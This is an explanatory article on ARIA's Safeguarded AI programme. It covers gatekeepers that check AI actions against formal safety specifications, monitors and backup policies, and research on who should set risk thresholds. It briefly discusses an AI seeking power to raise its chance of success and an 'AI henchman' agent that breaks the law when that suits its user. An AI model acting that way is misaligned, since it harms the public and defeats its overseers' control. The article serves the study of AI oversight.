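# ARIA's Safeguarded AI TA1.4: who decides what AI safety specifications require

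## The Safeguarded AI programme and its call on social questions

Technical Area 1.4 (TA1.4), "Sociotechnical Integration", is the part of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme that deals with who should decide what an AI system has to guarantee, and by what process. Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science and engineering. It began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original goal was to use mathematical proof to give AI systems quantified safety guarantees, like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Someone has to specify what the proof should establish, and in October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4m for TA1.4 research on who that should be. It went on to fund six teams. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency later gave up building specialised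 AI systems in favour of broader tools for verification, because AI had improved faster than the programme's designers expected.

### The gatekeeper plan

David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, founded the programme and wrote its thesis. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) opens with a criticism of how models are tested. Developers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst output they can. Both methods can expose problems, but finding none gives little confidence that the model is safe, because the public will use it in ways that no tester tried. Dalrymple wanted a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of an unsafe result, covering every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones.

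Balancing an electricity grid, one of the uses the thesis proposes, is a good running example. Suppose an AI controller decides, minute by minute, which power stations run, when batteries charge and which districts to disconnect when supply falls short.

The work begins with a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI acts. For the grid, it would cover lines, generators, demand, weather and how one failure sets off another. Some of its rules can assign probabilities to events such as lightning strikes, and others can leave a quantity open where nobody has grounds for a probability. Dalrymple expected AI assistants to draft much of the model under the supervision of grid engineers. Teams of people would then have to audit it, because every later step relies on the model being accurate.

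Next comes the safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must not let happen, usually with a limit on the probability of it happening. It refers to events in the world and not merely to the AI's outputs. The thesis gives a pattern: put an upper bound on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. On that pattern, a grid specification might read

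P(a hospital loses power during the year under the AI, and would not have lost it had the AI done nothing) ≤ ε.

The number ε is a risk threshold, the highest probability of the harm that counts as acceptable.

The AI then has to produce a proof certificate, which is data that lets a simple, trusted program check that the system meets its specification. One type that Dalrymple lists is the barrier certificate. For the grid, it could compare two copies that suffer the same weather and the same faults, one with the AI in charge and one without. The AI looks for a function B that assigns a number, zero or more, to every joint state of the two grids. B must be at least 1 in every bad state, where the hospital has lost power only on the AI's grid. B must also start at ε or below and never rise on average as time passes. If B meets these conditions, then by a standard theorem of probability, the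 chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most ε.

Finding such a function for a national grid may be extremely hard. Checking one is much easier, and the checker need not know how the AI found it. Engineers can keep the checker small enough to verify in its own right, so nobody has to trust the powerful and opaque system that did the searching. (Where full proofs prove too hard, Dalrymple also allowed a weaker kind of evidence, the record of a randomised calculation that is correct only in the limit.)

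The gatekeeper combines these parts and lets an AI agent act only where its behaviour is shown to meet the safety specification. If verification fails during operation, a backup policy that performs worse but has stronger guarantees takes over. A monitor also compares incoming data with the model to detect when the model no longer matches the world. The guarantees are conditional. A typical one is that if condition A holds now, the probability of B later lies within a certain range. If A includes "no storm worse than the worst in fifty years", the guarantee does not cover a worse storm.

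### Choices inside one line of mathematics

The grid specification looks like engineering, but several of its terms settle questions on which engineers have no special standing.

The specification defines the harm as loss of power to a hospital. It does not mention care homes or patients on dialysis at home. A controller could satisfy it by cutting off a poor district every time supply runs short, as long as the hospital keeps power. The specification also gives no duration, so it does not distinguish a two-second interruption covered by a backup generator from a six-hour one.

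The word "a" is also ambiguous. Suppose the country has 1,000 hospitals and ε is 1 in 10,000. If the limit applies to each hospital separately and failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses power in a given year is about 9.5%. If it applies to the whole set, that chance is 0.01%. If the hospitals all fail together in a single national blackout, the two readings give the same probability, but 1,000 hospitals lose power at once. A single probability cannot express how much worse that is. Safety engineers in nuclear energy and aviation therefore plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, and ARIA was interested in adapting these "societal risk curves" to AI.

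With this baseline, the specification limits the harm an AI adds but gives no credit for the harm it averts, a position with a long history in moral philosophy and many opponents. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance of losing power each year under today's human operators. A controller that prevents all of those outages but causes new ones with probability 0.5% makes the hospital four times safer, yet it fails if ε is 0.1%. A controller that neither prevents nor causes outages passes. The result also depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that nobody balances the grid, the grid would collapse within the year anyway, so hardly any outage would count as one the hospital would otherwise have escaped, and even a reckless controller would pass.

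The size of ε still has to be settled. A smaller value requires more reserve capacity, and the households that pay for it are not the same people as the patients who carry the remaining risk.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the rightful authority of a decision over the people it affects. The grid example shows how it differs from correctness, safety and public acceptance. The controller is correct if it meets its specification, and safe if it seldom causes hospitals to lose power. The public accepts it if nobody objects, though that may be only because nobody has heard of ε. The choice of ε is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it for the patients and households affected.

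Each of these can be present without the others. A grid company might choose the same figure that a careful public process would have reached, even though it had no right to set that figure alone. A public body with the right to decide might choose badly. ARIA's call for proposals does not define legitimacy, though it names representation, accountability and explanation among its sources.

The programme's later thesis blurs the idea somewhat. In version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, calls for specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection" and for institutions with the legitimacy to act on the results. But a researcher could in principle work out what people would endorse without giving anyone a say. Authority has to come from somewhere else, such as a vote, a mandate or consent.

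### The argument for TA1.4

ARIA's documents contain a case for this work, though in pieces. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. A developer can certify an AI system against any specification.
2. Specifications contain choices about risks that other people will bear.
3. Such choices need those people's authority.
4. Processes exist that can supply this authority and express the result in formal terms.

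If all of this is true, a programme that builds only the certification tools lacks something it needs that research can provide.

The claim that a system could be certified against any specification comes from the thesis, where Dalrymple sees "a substantial risk" that a recipe for meeting arbitrary specifications might serve ones "not adequately informed by all affected stakeholders". Strictly, the claim is too strong, because the modelling language must be able to express the specification and some system must be able to satisfy it. More importantly, the checker does not assess a specification's content, so one that protects only the hospitals in wealthy districts would yield a certificate just as valid as any other. Because the language is limited, harms that are easy to formalise, like a loss of voltage, may also crowd out harms that are not.

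Whether such choices need the authority of the people affected depends on how direct that authority must be. Engineers set a bridge's safety margin without polling drivers, under standards that regulators adopt under statute, and most people think that is good enough. An energy regulator could likewise set ε without a new kind of public process. The case for a new process is stronger where no regulator has a mandate, or where the regulator has never had to state precisely how many outages it will tolerate and against what baseline. Formal verification requires that statement. So the premise holds if authority can be delegated, but it then supports a more modest conclusion than "the public must write the specification".

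The claim that suitable processes exist is the least secure, and ARIA treated it as a research question. Its call cites several methods for collecting public input and work on their limits. In that second group, *On the stability of moral preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) treats the stability of people's moral judgments as a problem for computational methods of eliciting them.

### Would it be enough to rule out catastrophe?

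Dalrymple's earlier proposal, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), is a good test of the claim that specifications contain contestable choices. It accepts that human values are too fragile to specify and proposes specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. That would allow more time to work on the harder problem. If everyone agrees that extinction is bad, there may be little left to deliberate about.

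This narrows the disagreement, because people who disagree about care homes and electricity bills can still agree that an AI should not end civilisation. Dalrymple conceded that the absence of catastrophe is still hard to specify, but he said the difficulty lies in connecting human concepts to physical mechanisms, which is a scientific problem rather than a political one.

Readers of the post pressed Dalrymple on this. One raised the case of AI-driven persuasion that leaves all of humanity effectively insane, and asked how anyone could recognise it formally without first settling what counts as being misled. Dalrymple answered that the powerful AI would never offer moral arguments, only proofs that a plan meets its specification, and that "the normative arguments all take place before/while drafting the spec". This is a reasonable answer about controlling the AI, but it concedes the political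 point, because the people drafting the specification still have to make the moral choices. Another reader imagined self-replicating machines that dismantle everything and run vast computations on the remains. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of the computations, so banning it could lose much of the future's value, while permitting it could allow real disasters.

Dalrymple also suggested that the AI should gain nothing by raising its probability of success above a cap, such as 98%, because pursuing the last few percentage points might give it a reason to seize power. He wanted to penalise plans that depart from what would happen if no powerful AI acted. Both precautions are sensible, but the cap accepts some risk of failure on everyone's behalf to reduce the risk that an AI seizes control, and using the status quo as a baseline favours some people over others.

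Dalrymple also did not expect agreement. The last item on his list was to accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and look for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback. He proposed a "random dictator", one person drawn by lot to choose, as the fallback. A commenter objected that a few fanatics who want heretics tortured could then extort terrible concessions from everyone else. Dalrymple replied that the dictator could choose only among changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be in a world without superintelligence. The commenter answered that two fanatics could then block every improvement if each counts any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss and between them they regard everyone as a heretic. One way to avoid this is to disregard preferences about how badly other people should fare.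 Many would welcome that rule, but adopting it is a value judgment that somebody has to make.

Limiting specifications to catastrophic harms therefore reduces the number of choices but doesn't eliminate them. That limit also could never have worked for most of what Safeguarded AI set out to build, because grids, supply chains and clinical trials need specifications about ordinary harms, where people disagree most.

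### The move into TA1

The first version of the programme thesis, from February 2024, placed the social research in the machine learning area, the programme's original Technical Area 2. A revision later that year (headed v1.1, but V1.2 in the file name) moved it to TA1, which builds the common modelling language, software and interfaces, as TA1.4. Dalrymple's reasons were that the work was part of the scaffolding any successful application would need, and that ARIA expected to fund several academic groups with overlapping strengths who would publish openly, whereas the machine learning area was to be one large effort in a single institution.

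Dalrymple planned for the machine learning area to operate under strict non-disclosure agreements and to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets, since its results could help people misuse AI. Research on public authority would have suffered under those restrictions. If it had stayed in that area, the organisation building the most dangerous part of the programme would also have housed the research on how to oversee it. Avoiding this may be the best argument for the change, although Dalrymple did not mention it.

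In its revised thesis, ARIA asked TA1.4 to develop ways for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, to suggest bargaining solutions, and to make "go/no-go" decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. ARIA expected two to four teams to do this work.

### The call of October 2024

ARIA opened the call on 15 October 2024 and gave applicants until 2 January 2025 to send a proposal of at most four pages. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offers £3.4m, a little under 6% of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, and sets aside another £1m for a later phase on the social effects of the technology. The guidelines, ARIA's *Programme Call* (2024), required applicants to show that their problem was "plausibly critical" to the success of Safeguarded AI.

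The call gives five examples of open problems:

- **Deliberation.** Which tools and processes best let representative groups decide on specifications, risk thresholds or conditions of success for a given application?
- **Bargaining.** Which rules of social choice (the mathematical study of how to combine many people's judgments) or bargaining can handle goals and risk tolerances that stakeholders cannot reconcile?
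- **Governing the technology in society.** How can a society draw out its own risk curves, and what else would make its control of these systems legitimate?
- **Governing the developers.** What decision-making structures would keep an AI organisation attentive to the risks and benefits it creates for everyone else, above all when a release or experiment might leak powerful malware?
- **Economic stewardship.** If the technology automates valuable work, how can the gains be shared justly and harms such as unemployment be offset?

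ARIA also welcomed other proposals. It intended to judge every project by its ability to shape the design and deployment of Safeguarded AI systems, during and after the programme, by producing one or more of the following: mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making processes that an organisation could legally adopt, and philosophical or strategic insights. The call's examples tied this social research closely to the engineering. A theory might become the problem specification for training verification systems in the machine learning area, and a decision-making process might enter the bylaws of the organisation running that area. ARIA cancelled the machine learning area in 2025, which removed the intended user of both outputs.

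ARIA required all results to be open-access and all software, including its code and documentation, to be open-source. It did so partly to help ideas circulate and partly because it imagined the TA1 tools as the platform for a global system in which different parties verify claims about one another's AI against internationally agreed norms. Rival governments would have little reason to trust a checker they could not inspect or a threshold whose origin they could not trace.

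ARIA funded six projects, the most the call allowed. The table's last column shows which of the five problems each project is closest to, based mainly on the project's title.

| Institution | Leads | Project | Nearest problem in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Aviv Ovadya | Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | Deliberation; also governing the developers |
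| University of Warwick | Markus Brill | Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach | Bargaining |
| Institute for Law & AI | Cullen O'Keefe | Law-following AI | Governing the technology in society |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe | Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | No close match; perhaps deliberation |
| Centre for Future Generations | Alex Petropoulos | AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations | Governing the developers |
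| University of Birmingham; CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe; Yang Zhang | Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Governing the technology in society |

The first project has two entries because the AI & Democracy Foundation says its work for ARIA covers both deliberative specifications and the governance of AI organisations.

No project title addresses economic stewardship. That problem's place was uncertain from the start, since ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the official procurement notice of the same day, lists only the other four. Whether anyone applied to work on it is unknown. Ammann still named the fair sharing of benefits among TA1.4's leading concerns in 2026.

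The amount of at least one award is public. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page introduces the six teams without giving sums, but the agency publishes quarterly lists of contracts and grants above £25,000. One list shows that on 7 April 2025 ARIA awarded the AI & Democracy Foundation £849,988 over 18 months, a quarter of the advertised budget. The lists label awards by programme and not by technical area, so a recipient's name alone may not show which area a grant funded. For example, ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) records a Safeguarded AI grant of £623,522 to the University of Birmingham, dated 2 February 2025, nine days before ARIA was due to tell TA1.4 applicants whether they had succeeded.

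## Deliberating about acceptable risk and combining people's answers

Two of the six teams study how a group of people could choose a number like the ε in the grid specification. The AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberation, in which people hear evidence, reason together and may change their minds. The team led from Warwick works on aggregation, in which a stated rule combines fixed answers into one decision.

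A specification writer needs both deliberation and a rule for combining people's answers. Suppose a panel starts by asking how often a hospital may lose power, and a member on home dialysis explains that an outage endangers her as well. The panel may decide that the specification should cover home patients too. A voting rule could not have made that change, because it only chooses among the options it is given. But discussion seldom ends in agreement on a number. If half the panel will accept an outage every 1,000 years and the other half insists on 100,000, the writer needs a rule for combining the two answers. The panel should choose that rule before anyone knows whose answer it favours.

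### Who sets the limits now

At present, AI companies mostly set their own limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they judge whether a risk is acceptable using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. They often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require. The public seems to have little part in these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for how it set its risk tolerance, citing a lack of evidence that the developer had asked the public what risks they would accept.

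The thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes three companies' policies on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's lower threshold applies when a model has certain abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category but kept testing for cyberattack abilities. Because companies often rely on private tests, a company can weaken its threshold and still claim to match its competitors.

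Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that any company may exceed. It is measured in expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. They can fill in the formula for cyberattacks, though many of the inputs are their own illustrative estimates, but they judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. A common measure would let outsiders compare companies, but people would still have to decide how much expected harm to accept. The paper looks to legislation for a benchmark, including a Californian law that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

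The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". If that is right, a public panel can advise ministers but not bind them.

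Ministers would still need advice, because they have few precedents to copy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and points to aviation, where the standard is one in a billion. It also notes that AI is moving into work such as emergency triage, where people used to rely on instinct and left no accident record from which to derive a figure. Experts agreed the aviation standard among themselves, so it shows that an industry can work to an explicit number but gives little evidence on whether the public can choose one.

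### How much worse is a large accident?

The societal risk curves that ARIA hoped to adapt to AI are usually F-N curves, in which F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A limit is then a line that the curve must stay below. Here are two such limits, invented for illustration:

| Accidents killing at least | Limit of 0.001/N | Limit of 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
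| 10 people | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 people | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

The limits are the same for accidents in general, but the limit on the right is 100 times stricter for accidents that kill at least 100 people.

Suppose one grid controller causes a blackout with 10 deaths every 125,000 years, and another causes a blackout with 100 deaths every 1.25 million years. Both kill an average of 8 people per 100,000 years. Both meet the 0.001/N limit, but only the first meets the 0.001/N² limit.

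Measurements of the grid could not settle which exponent is right. Someone who prefers the square might say that a disaster on that scale overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a community. Someone who prefers 0.001/N might answer that a person who dies alone loses just as much as one who dies among a hundred, and that money spent on preventing rare disasters could save more lives elsewhere.

The question doesn't arise in a calculation of expected harm, because a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each count the same as one that costs $1 billion.

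### The AI & Democracy Foundation's panels

A panel could argue about that exponent, and the AI & Democracy Foundation wants to organise such panels. The foundation, a Californian non-profit run by Aviv Ovadya, favours representative deliberations such as citizens' assemblies. In these, a group selected by lot to resemble the population hears from experts, discusses the matter and makes recommendations. According to the foundation's *About* page, its staff have designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberations for governments and public utilities, and co-wrote the United Nations handbook on citizens' assemblies.

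For ARIA, the foundation plans to design deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications, and to coordinate putting them into practice. ARIA lists no partner institution for the project. The foundation's *Adoption* page describes the plan and offers an example guide for staff who commission a deliberation from an outside provider. The page reports no specification written by a panel, so it gives no evidence yet on whether a panel can write one precise enough for a proof checker.

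Before the grant, Ovadya et al. (2024) proposed a scale in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* for how democratically an organisation makes decisions in a given domain. Outsiders can also use it to hold AI companies to account. A grid company that polls its customers about ε and then picks its own figure would sit near the bottom of the scale, and one whose bylaws require it to use a panel's figure would sit near the top. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the scale does not cover which decisions an organisation ought to make democratically.

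Critics of elicitation object that people's stated preferences are unstable, so a panel might give a different answer next month. Deliberation partly answers this objection, because it is meant to let people change their minds after hearing evidence. But panelists might also change their minds for bad reasons, such as the chair having spoken last. One way to tell the difference would be to give the same evidence to two panels from the same population. If one panel's limit were a hundred times the other's, a specification writer would have little reason to trust either.

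Using AI to run deliberations more cheaply raises another concern, because whoever controls the software that summarises a discussion can bias it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such deliberation.

### Why the median?

Suppose five panel members still disagree after talking, and the highest yearly risks of a blackout they will accept are 0.01, 0.001, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The mean is about 0.0024 and the median, the middle answer, is 0.001. If the first member says 0.1 instead of 0.01, the mean rises to about 0.02, while the median does not change.

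Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based rules for numerical thresholds for this reason: they limit the influence of outliers and of strategic answers. The most cautious member gains nothing by claiming to accept no risk at all, because her answer is already below the middle, and a higher answer could only push the median up. (Boehmer belongs to the Warwick-led team, but the paper acknowledges only Austrian funding, so it is not an output of the ARIA project.)

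The mean also depends on the units. If the same five people give their limits as years between blackouts, the answers are 100, 1,000, 1,000, 10,000 and 1 million. Their mean is about 202,000 years, or a yearly risk of roughly 0.000005, which is nearly 500 times stricter than the mean of the probabilities. The median is once in 1,000 years either way.

However, the median ignores how far away the other answers are, whether or not they are honest. Although the rule is hard to manipulate, the most cautious member still faces 1,000 times the risk she accepts, which could be serious if she depends on a ventilator at home.

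The result also depends heavily on who takes part. If two more people with her limit of 0.000001 joined, the median of the seven answers would fall to 0.0001, a tenth of what it was. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, often including the general public, but leave open how to identify stakeholders and how much weight to give each. They suggest that a deliberative council could settle the weights, but someone would then have to choose the council, which raises the same problem again. A parliament can stop this regress because it already has authority over the people concerned. That is a good reason to let it define the group, even if a panel then sets the limit.

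### Giving minorities a veto

The Warwick-led project addresses the problem of the outvoted minority and aims to combine people's safety specifications for use in a gatekeeper. Markus Brill leads the team, which also includes Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the project's funding, and three of the team co-wrote it. The paper examines which options a society should consent to, such as which actions a grid controller may take without human approval. Each person ranks the options and marks those they find acceptable. A rule then uses these answers to return a set of options, which may include all of them or none.

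One of their rules gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a fraction s of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it. With ten options, a united quarter of the voters can block the two it likes least if it finds both unacceptable.

On its own, this rule lets through options that almost nobody wants, because opponents who disagree about everything else cannot form a group. In at least half of the nine political surveys the authors tried, it accepted an option that about 4% of voters or fewer approved of. The authors therefore prefer a version that compares the objectors with the people who approve of the option, not with the whole electorate. If 25 people object and 75 approve, the objectors' strength is 25/75, or a third, and they can block their worst three options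 out of ten. Objectors who outnumber an option's supporters can always block it.

The paper tests its rules on five datasets. Simple majority approval let through an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of 319 cases about AI answers to ethical prompts, and in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a kidney. The preferred rule never did, by definition, so the useful finding is how often a simple majority overrides a united minority. None of the datasets includes questions about limits on accidents, and the paper assumes that everyone answers truthfully.

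### Mixtures that everyone accepts

Another paper gives every stakeholder a veto. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, also acknowledge ARIA's support. They look for a mixture of systems that clears everyone's minimum standard when no single system does. If x₁, …, xₘ are the shares of use that go to m systems, and u₁, …, uₘ are the values a person puts on them, that person accepts the mixture when

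x₁u₁ + … + xₘuₘ ≥ τ,

where τ is the person's private minimum.

To illustrate, suppose system A fails 10% of the time with an output of 100, and system B fails 0.5% of the time with an output of 55. One party insists on failures of at most 2%, and the other on an average output of at least 60. Neither system satisfies both. If A runs for a share p of the time, the demands are

0.5 + 9.5p ≤ 2 and 55 + 45p ≥ 60,

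so any p between about 11.1% and 15.8% will do. If the first party insists on 1%, p can be at most 5.3% and agreement is impossible.

The algorithm needs only a yes or no from each party on the mixtures it proposes, not these numbers. Suppose it starts with A alone and the safety-minded party refuses. It then offers that party different mixtures, halving the range each time, until it finds the limit of 15.8%. The other party accepts that share, and the search ends without anyone learning the other party's minimum. With a 1% limit, the other party would refuse, and the algorithm would find that party's limit too and report that no mixture works.

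That report is useful because the developer can see whose demands conflict and try to build a better system. When no mixture satisfies everyone, there is a group of stakeholders, no larger than the number of systems, who cannot agree on one among themselves. This is true however many stakeholders there are. If the developer has to choose anyway, how far a mixture breaks each limit matters. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) examines this problem.

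Averages can be misleading because people still face a 10% failure rate whenever A is running. If the operator always runs A in the same district, that district bears most of the risk even though the overall figure stays below 2%.

Mistaken answers are also a problem. If the safety-minded party wrongly accepts an even split early, the search never goes back below half and settles on a mixture that fails 5.25% of the time. Asking important questions twice would help. Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work.

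They also set strategic answers aside, which matters more, because giving each party a veto rewards bluffing. Suppose the second party falsely claims to need an output of 62. That requires A at least 15.6% of the time, which the first party can just tolerate, so the bluff works. But if the first party has also bluffed, by claiming a limit of 1.6%, which allows A at most 11.6% of the time, the algorithm reports that agreement is impossible when it is not. Using the median answer resists this kind of lying, but it overrides cautious people, whom a unanimity rule protects.

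### Impossibility theorems

Kenneth Arrow proved a general form of that trade-off in 1951. With three or more options, a rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can't meet all three of these conditions unless it copies one person's ranking: it works for every possible set of individual rankings, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and it compares any two options only by how people rank those two. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that any rule for picking a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes lets a person get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences, unless one person dictates the result.

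These theorems apply to rules that must handle every possible ranking. When people choose a threshold on a single scale, they usually like a threshold less the further it is from the one they prefer, and under that condition neither theorem rules out using the median. The project's papers avoid the theorems in another way, by asking for a set of acceptable options or for any mixture that everyone accepts, and by allowing the answer "none", in which case the status quo presumably continues.

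The difficulty returns when a specification contains several choices. Suppose the grid can cover care homes or meet a stricter limit at no extra cost, but needs more reserve capacity to do both:

| | Cover care homes? | Stricter limit? | Pay for more capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but no controller can deliver what the majority wants. Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on choosing measures and thresholds together. Voting on complete packages would avoid the contradiction, but Arrow's theorem applies again when there are three or more. Deliberation may help most at this stage by narrowing the packages to a few that people understand.

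### Can lay people judge a formal specification?

Few members of a citizens' assembly could read a barrier certificate, and many would struggle to say how a risk of one in a million differs from one in ten million. Bachmann and colleagues accept that many technical choices are too specialised for the public to make directly, but they warn that developers can easily use this as an excuse to disregard public opinion. People may have firm views about what a system does without having any about how it works. Civil society groups or regulators with technical expertise could also represent the public.

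A panel can judge a specification without reading the formula. Engineers could describe a winter evening on which the controller cuts off a poor district for six hours to keep a hospital running, and tell the panel that the draft specification permits this. If the panel objects, the engineers have to change the draft. The AI & Democracy Foundation is exploring a related idea, which it calls "case law" for AI. But the panel can only judge the cases someone thinks to show it, while the proof covers every case in the model. Dalrymple made much the same complaint about testing AI systems with a finite set of questions.

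## Taking specifications from law and from people's values

A safety specification could come from existing law or from people's values, as well as from a panel or a vote. Statutes, licences and court rulings already bind whoever runs an electricity grid, and the institutions that made them have authority over the patients and households concerned. Cullen O'Keefe's team at the Institute for Law & AI wants AI agents to obey rules of this kind. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to model the values and norms behind an answer like "once in 1,000 years", because the answer alone leaves out the person's reasons for giving it.

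### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines a law-following AI as an agent that serves its user loyally but rigorously complies with a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. It refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If a grid company told a law-following AI that controls its grid to cut costs by 5%, the AI would not falsify safety records to do so.

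The paper contrasts a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when that suits its user. A henchman may behave well most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Holding the company liable afterwards gives a henchman more reason to behave, but only up to a point. If the fine is £10 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is £500,000, so a henchman would still have reason to commit any breach worth more than that, which a law-following agent would refuse to do.

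The argument for such agents starts from the prediction that agents able to do anything an expert can do at a computer will be able to commit fraud, extortion and many other crimes. Making them obey their users won't prevent these crimes, because some users want to break the law. Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will do what an honest user intends.

The next premise is that lawsuits and fines are not enough. O'Keefe and colleagues point to undetected breaches, harms whose cause nobody can prove, and companies that cannot pay. Governments worry them most, because the state and its officials often have legal immunity. At the team's workshop on the idea, some participants thought liability could work for private companies. Others replied that insurers would pay the damages, and that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Few disputed the point about governments,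 so the case is stronger for an AI that helps to run prisons than for one that runs a private company's grid.

The proposal also needs AI that understands law. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, which is now realistic. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sat law school exams in 2022, its best grade was a B. By 2025 the company's o3 model had received several A+ grades, and newer models are stronger.

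But an agent can know the law and still break it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it essential to verify that agents obey the law before giving them government power. The longer article suggests requiring a minimum score on an evaluation, but an evaluation can miss cases. A gatekeeper could block illegal actions whatever the agent's motives, though someone would first have to state the law formally.

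Finally, the authors argue that law is a more legitimate source of limits than values chosen by an AI company, because elected representatives make it, independent courts interpret it, and there are accepted ways to settle disputes about its meaning. The authors make this claim about republics, so it is not a reason to want law-following agents under a dictatorship.

The article's author note lists no funder, and the idea goes back to posts O'Keefe published in 2022. The output that credits ARIA is *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the report of the workshop that brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025. It summarises their discussions and reports no experiment of its own.

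### Reasonable care on the grid

Much of the law that applies to a grid operator contains no numbers. If a patient dies because a hospital lost power, a court may ask whether the operator took reasonable care. A specification writer has to turn "reasonable care" into a condition that can be proved.

One well-known approach compares costs. If a precaution costs B a year and lowers the yearly probability of a loss L by P, reasonable care requires it when

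B < P × L.

Suppose a battery costs £60,000 a year and lowers a hospital's annual risk of an outage by one percentage point. If an outage does £10 million of harm, the battery prevents £100,000 of expected harm a year, so the operator should install it.

Jurors seem to reason differently. The workshop report describes a study in which people judging negligence cared much more about how common a precaution was than about its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars favour the economic test. Language models did the same. If hardly any operator installs such batteries, a jury might excuse one who didn't. The specification writer would have to choose between the formula's answer and the jury's.

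Another proposal in the report sets a numerical limit more directly. An AI acts unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. The controller that cut a hospital's yearly risk of an outage from 2% to 0.5% failed a limit on added harm, but it passes this test because 0.5% is below any average of the two figures.

The test works less well once AI has replaced the human operators. When many controllers run local grids, some will fail because they are worse than average, even if they are all very safe. A single controller running the only national grid would always pass, however dangerous it is, because its own rate is the average. A regulator could fix the comparison at the last rate recorded for human operators, but the regulator, not negligence law, would then have set the risk threshold.

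### Two laws that conflict

Suppose one law requires the operator to keep hospitals supplied and another limits a polluting power station to 500 hours a year. On a freezing December night, the station has used up its hours and no other source can keep the hospitals running. If such a night comes in one year out of twenty, every possible controller breaks at least one of the laws in those years, so no one could correctly certify a violation rate below 5% for the two laws together.

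When laws conflict, a later statute usually prevails over an earlier one, and a specific provision over a general one. Where these rules give no answer, a human manager might run the power station and explain the decision to the regulator afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues are similarly open to AI agents taking some legal risk, and suggest that an agent might decide what to do by predicting how a court would rule.

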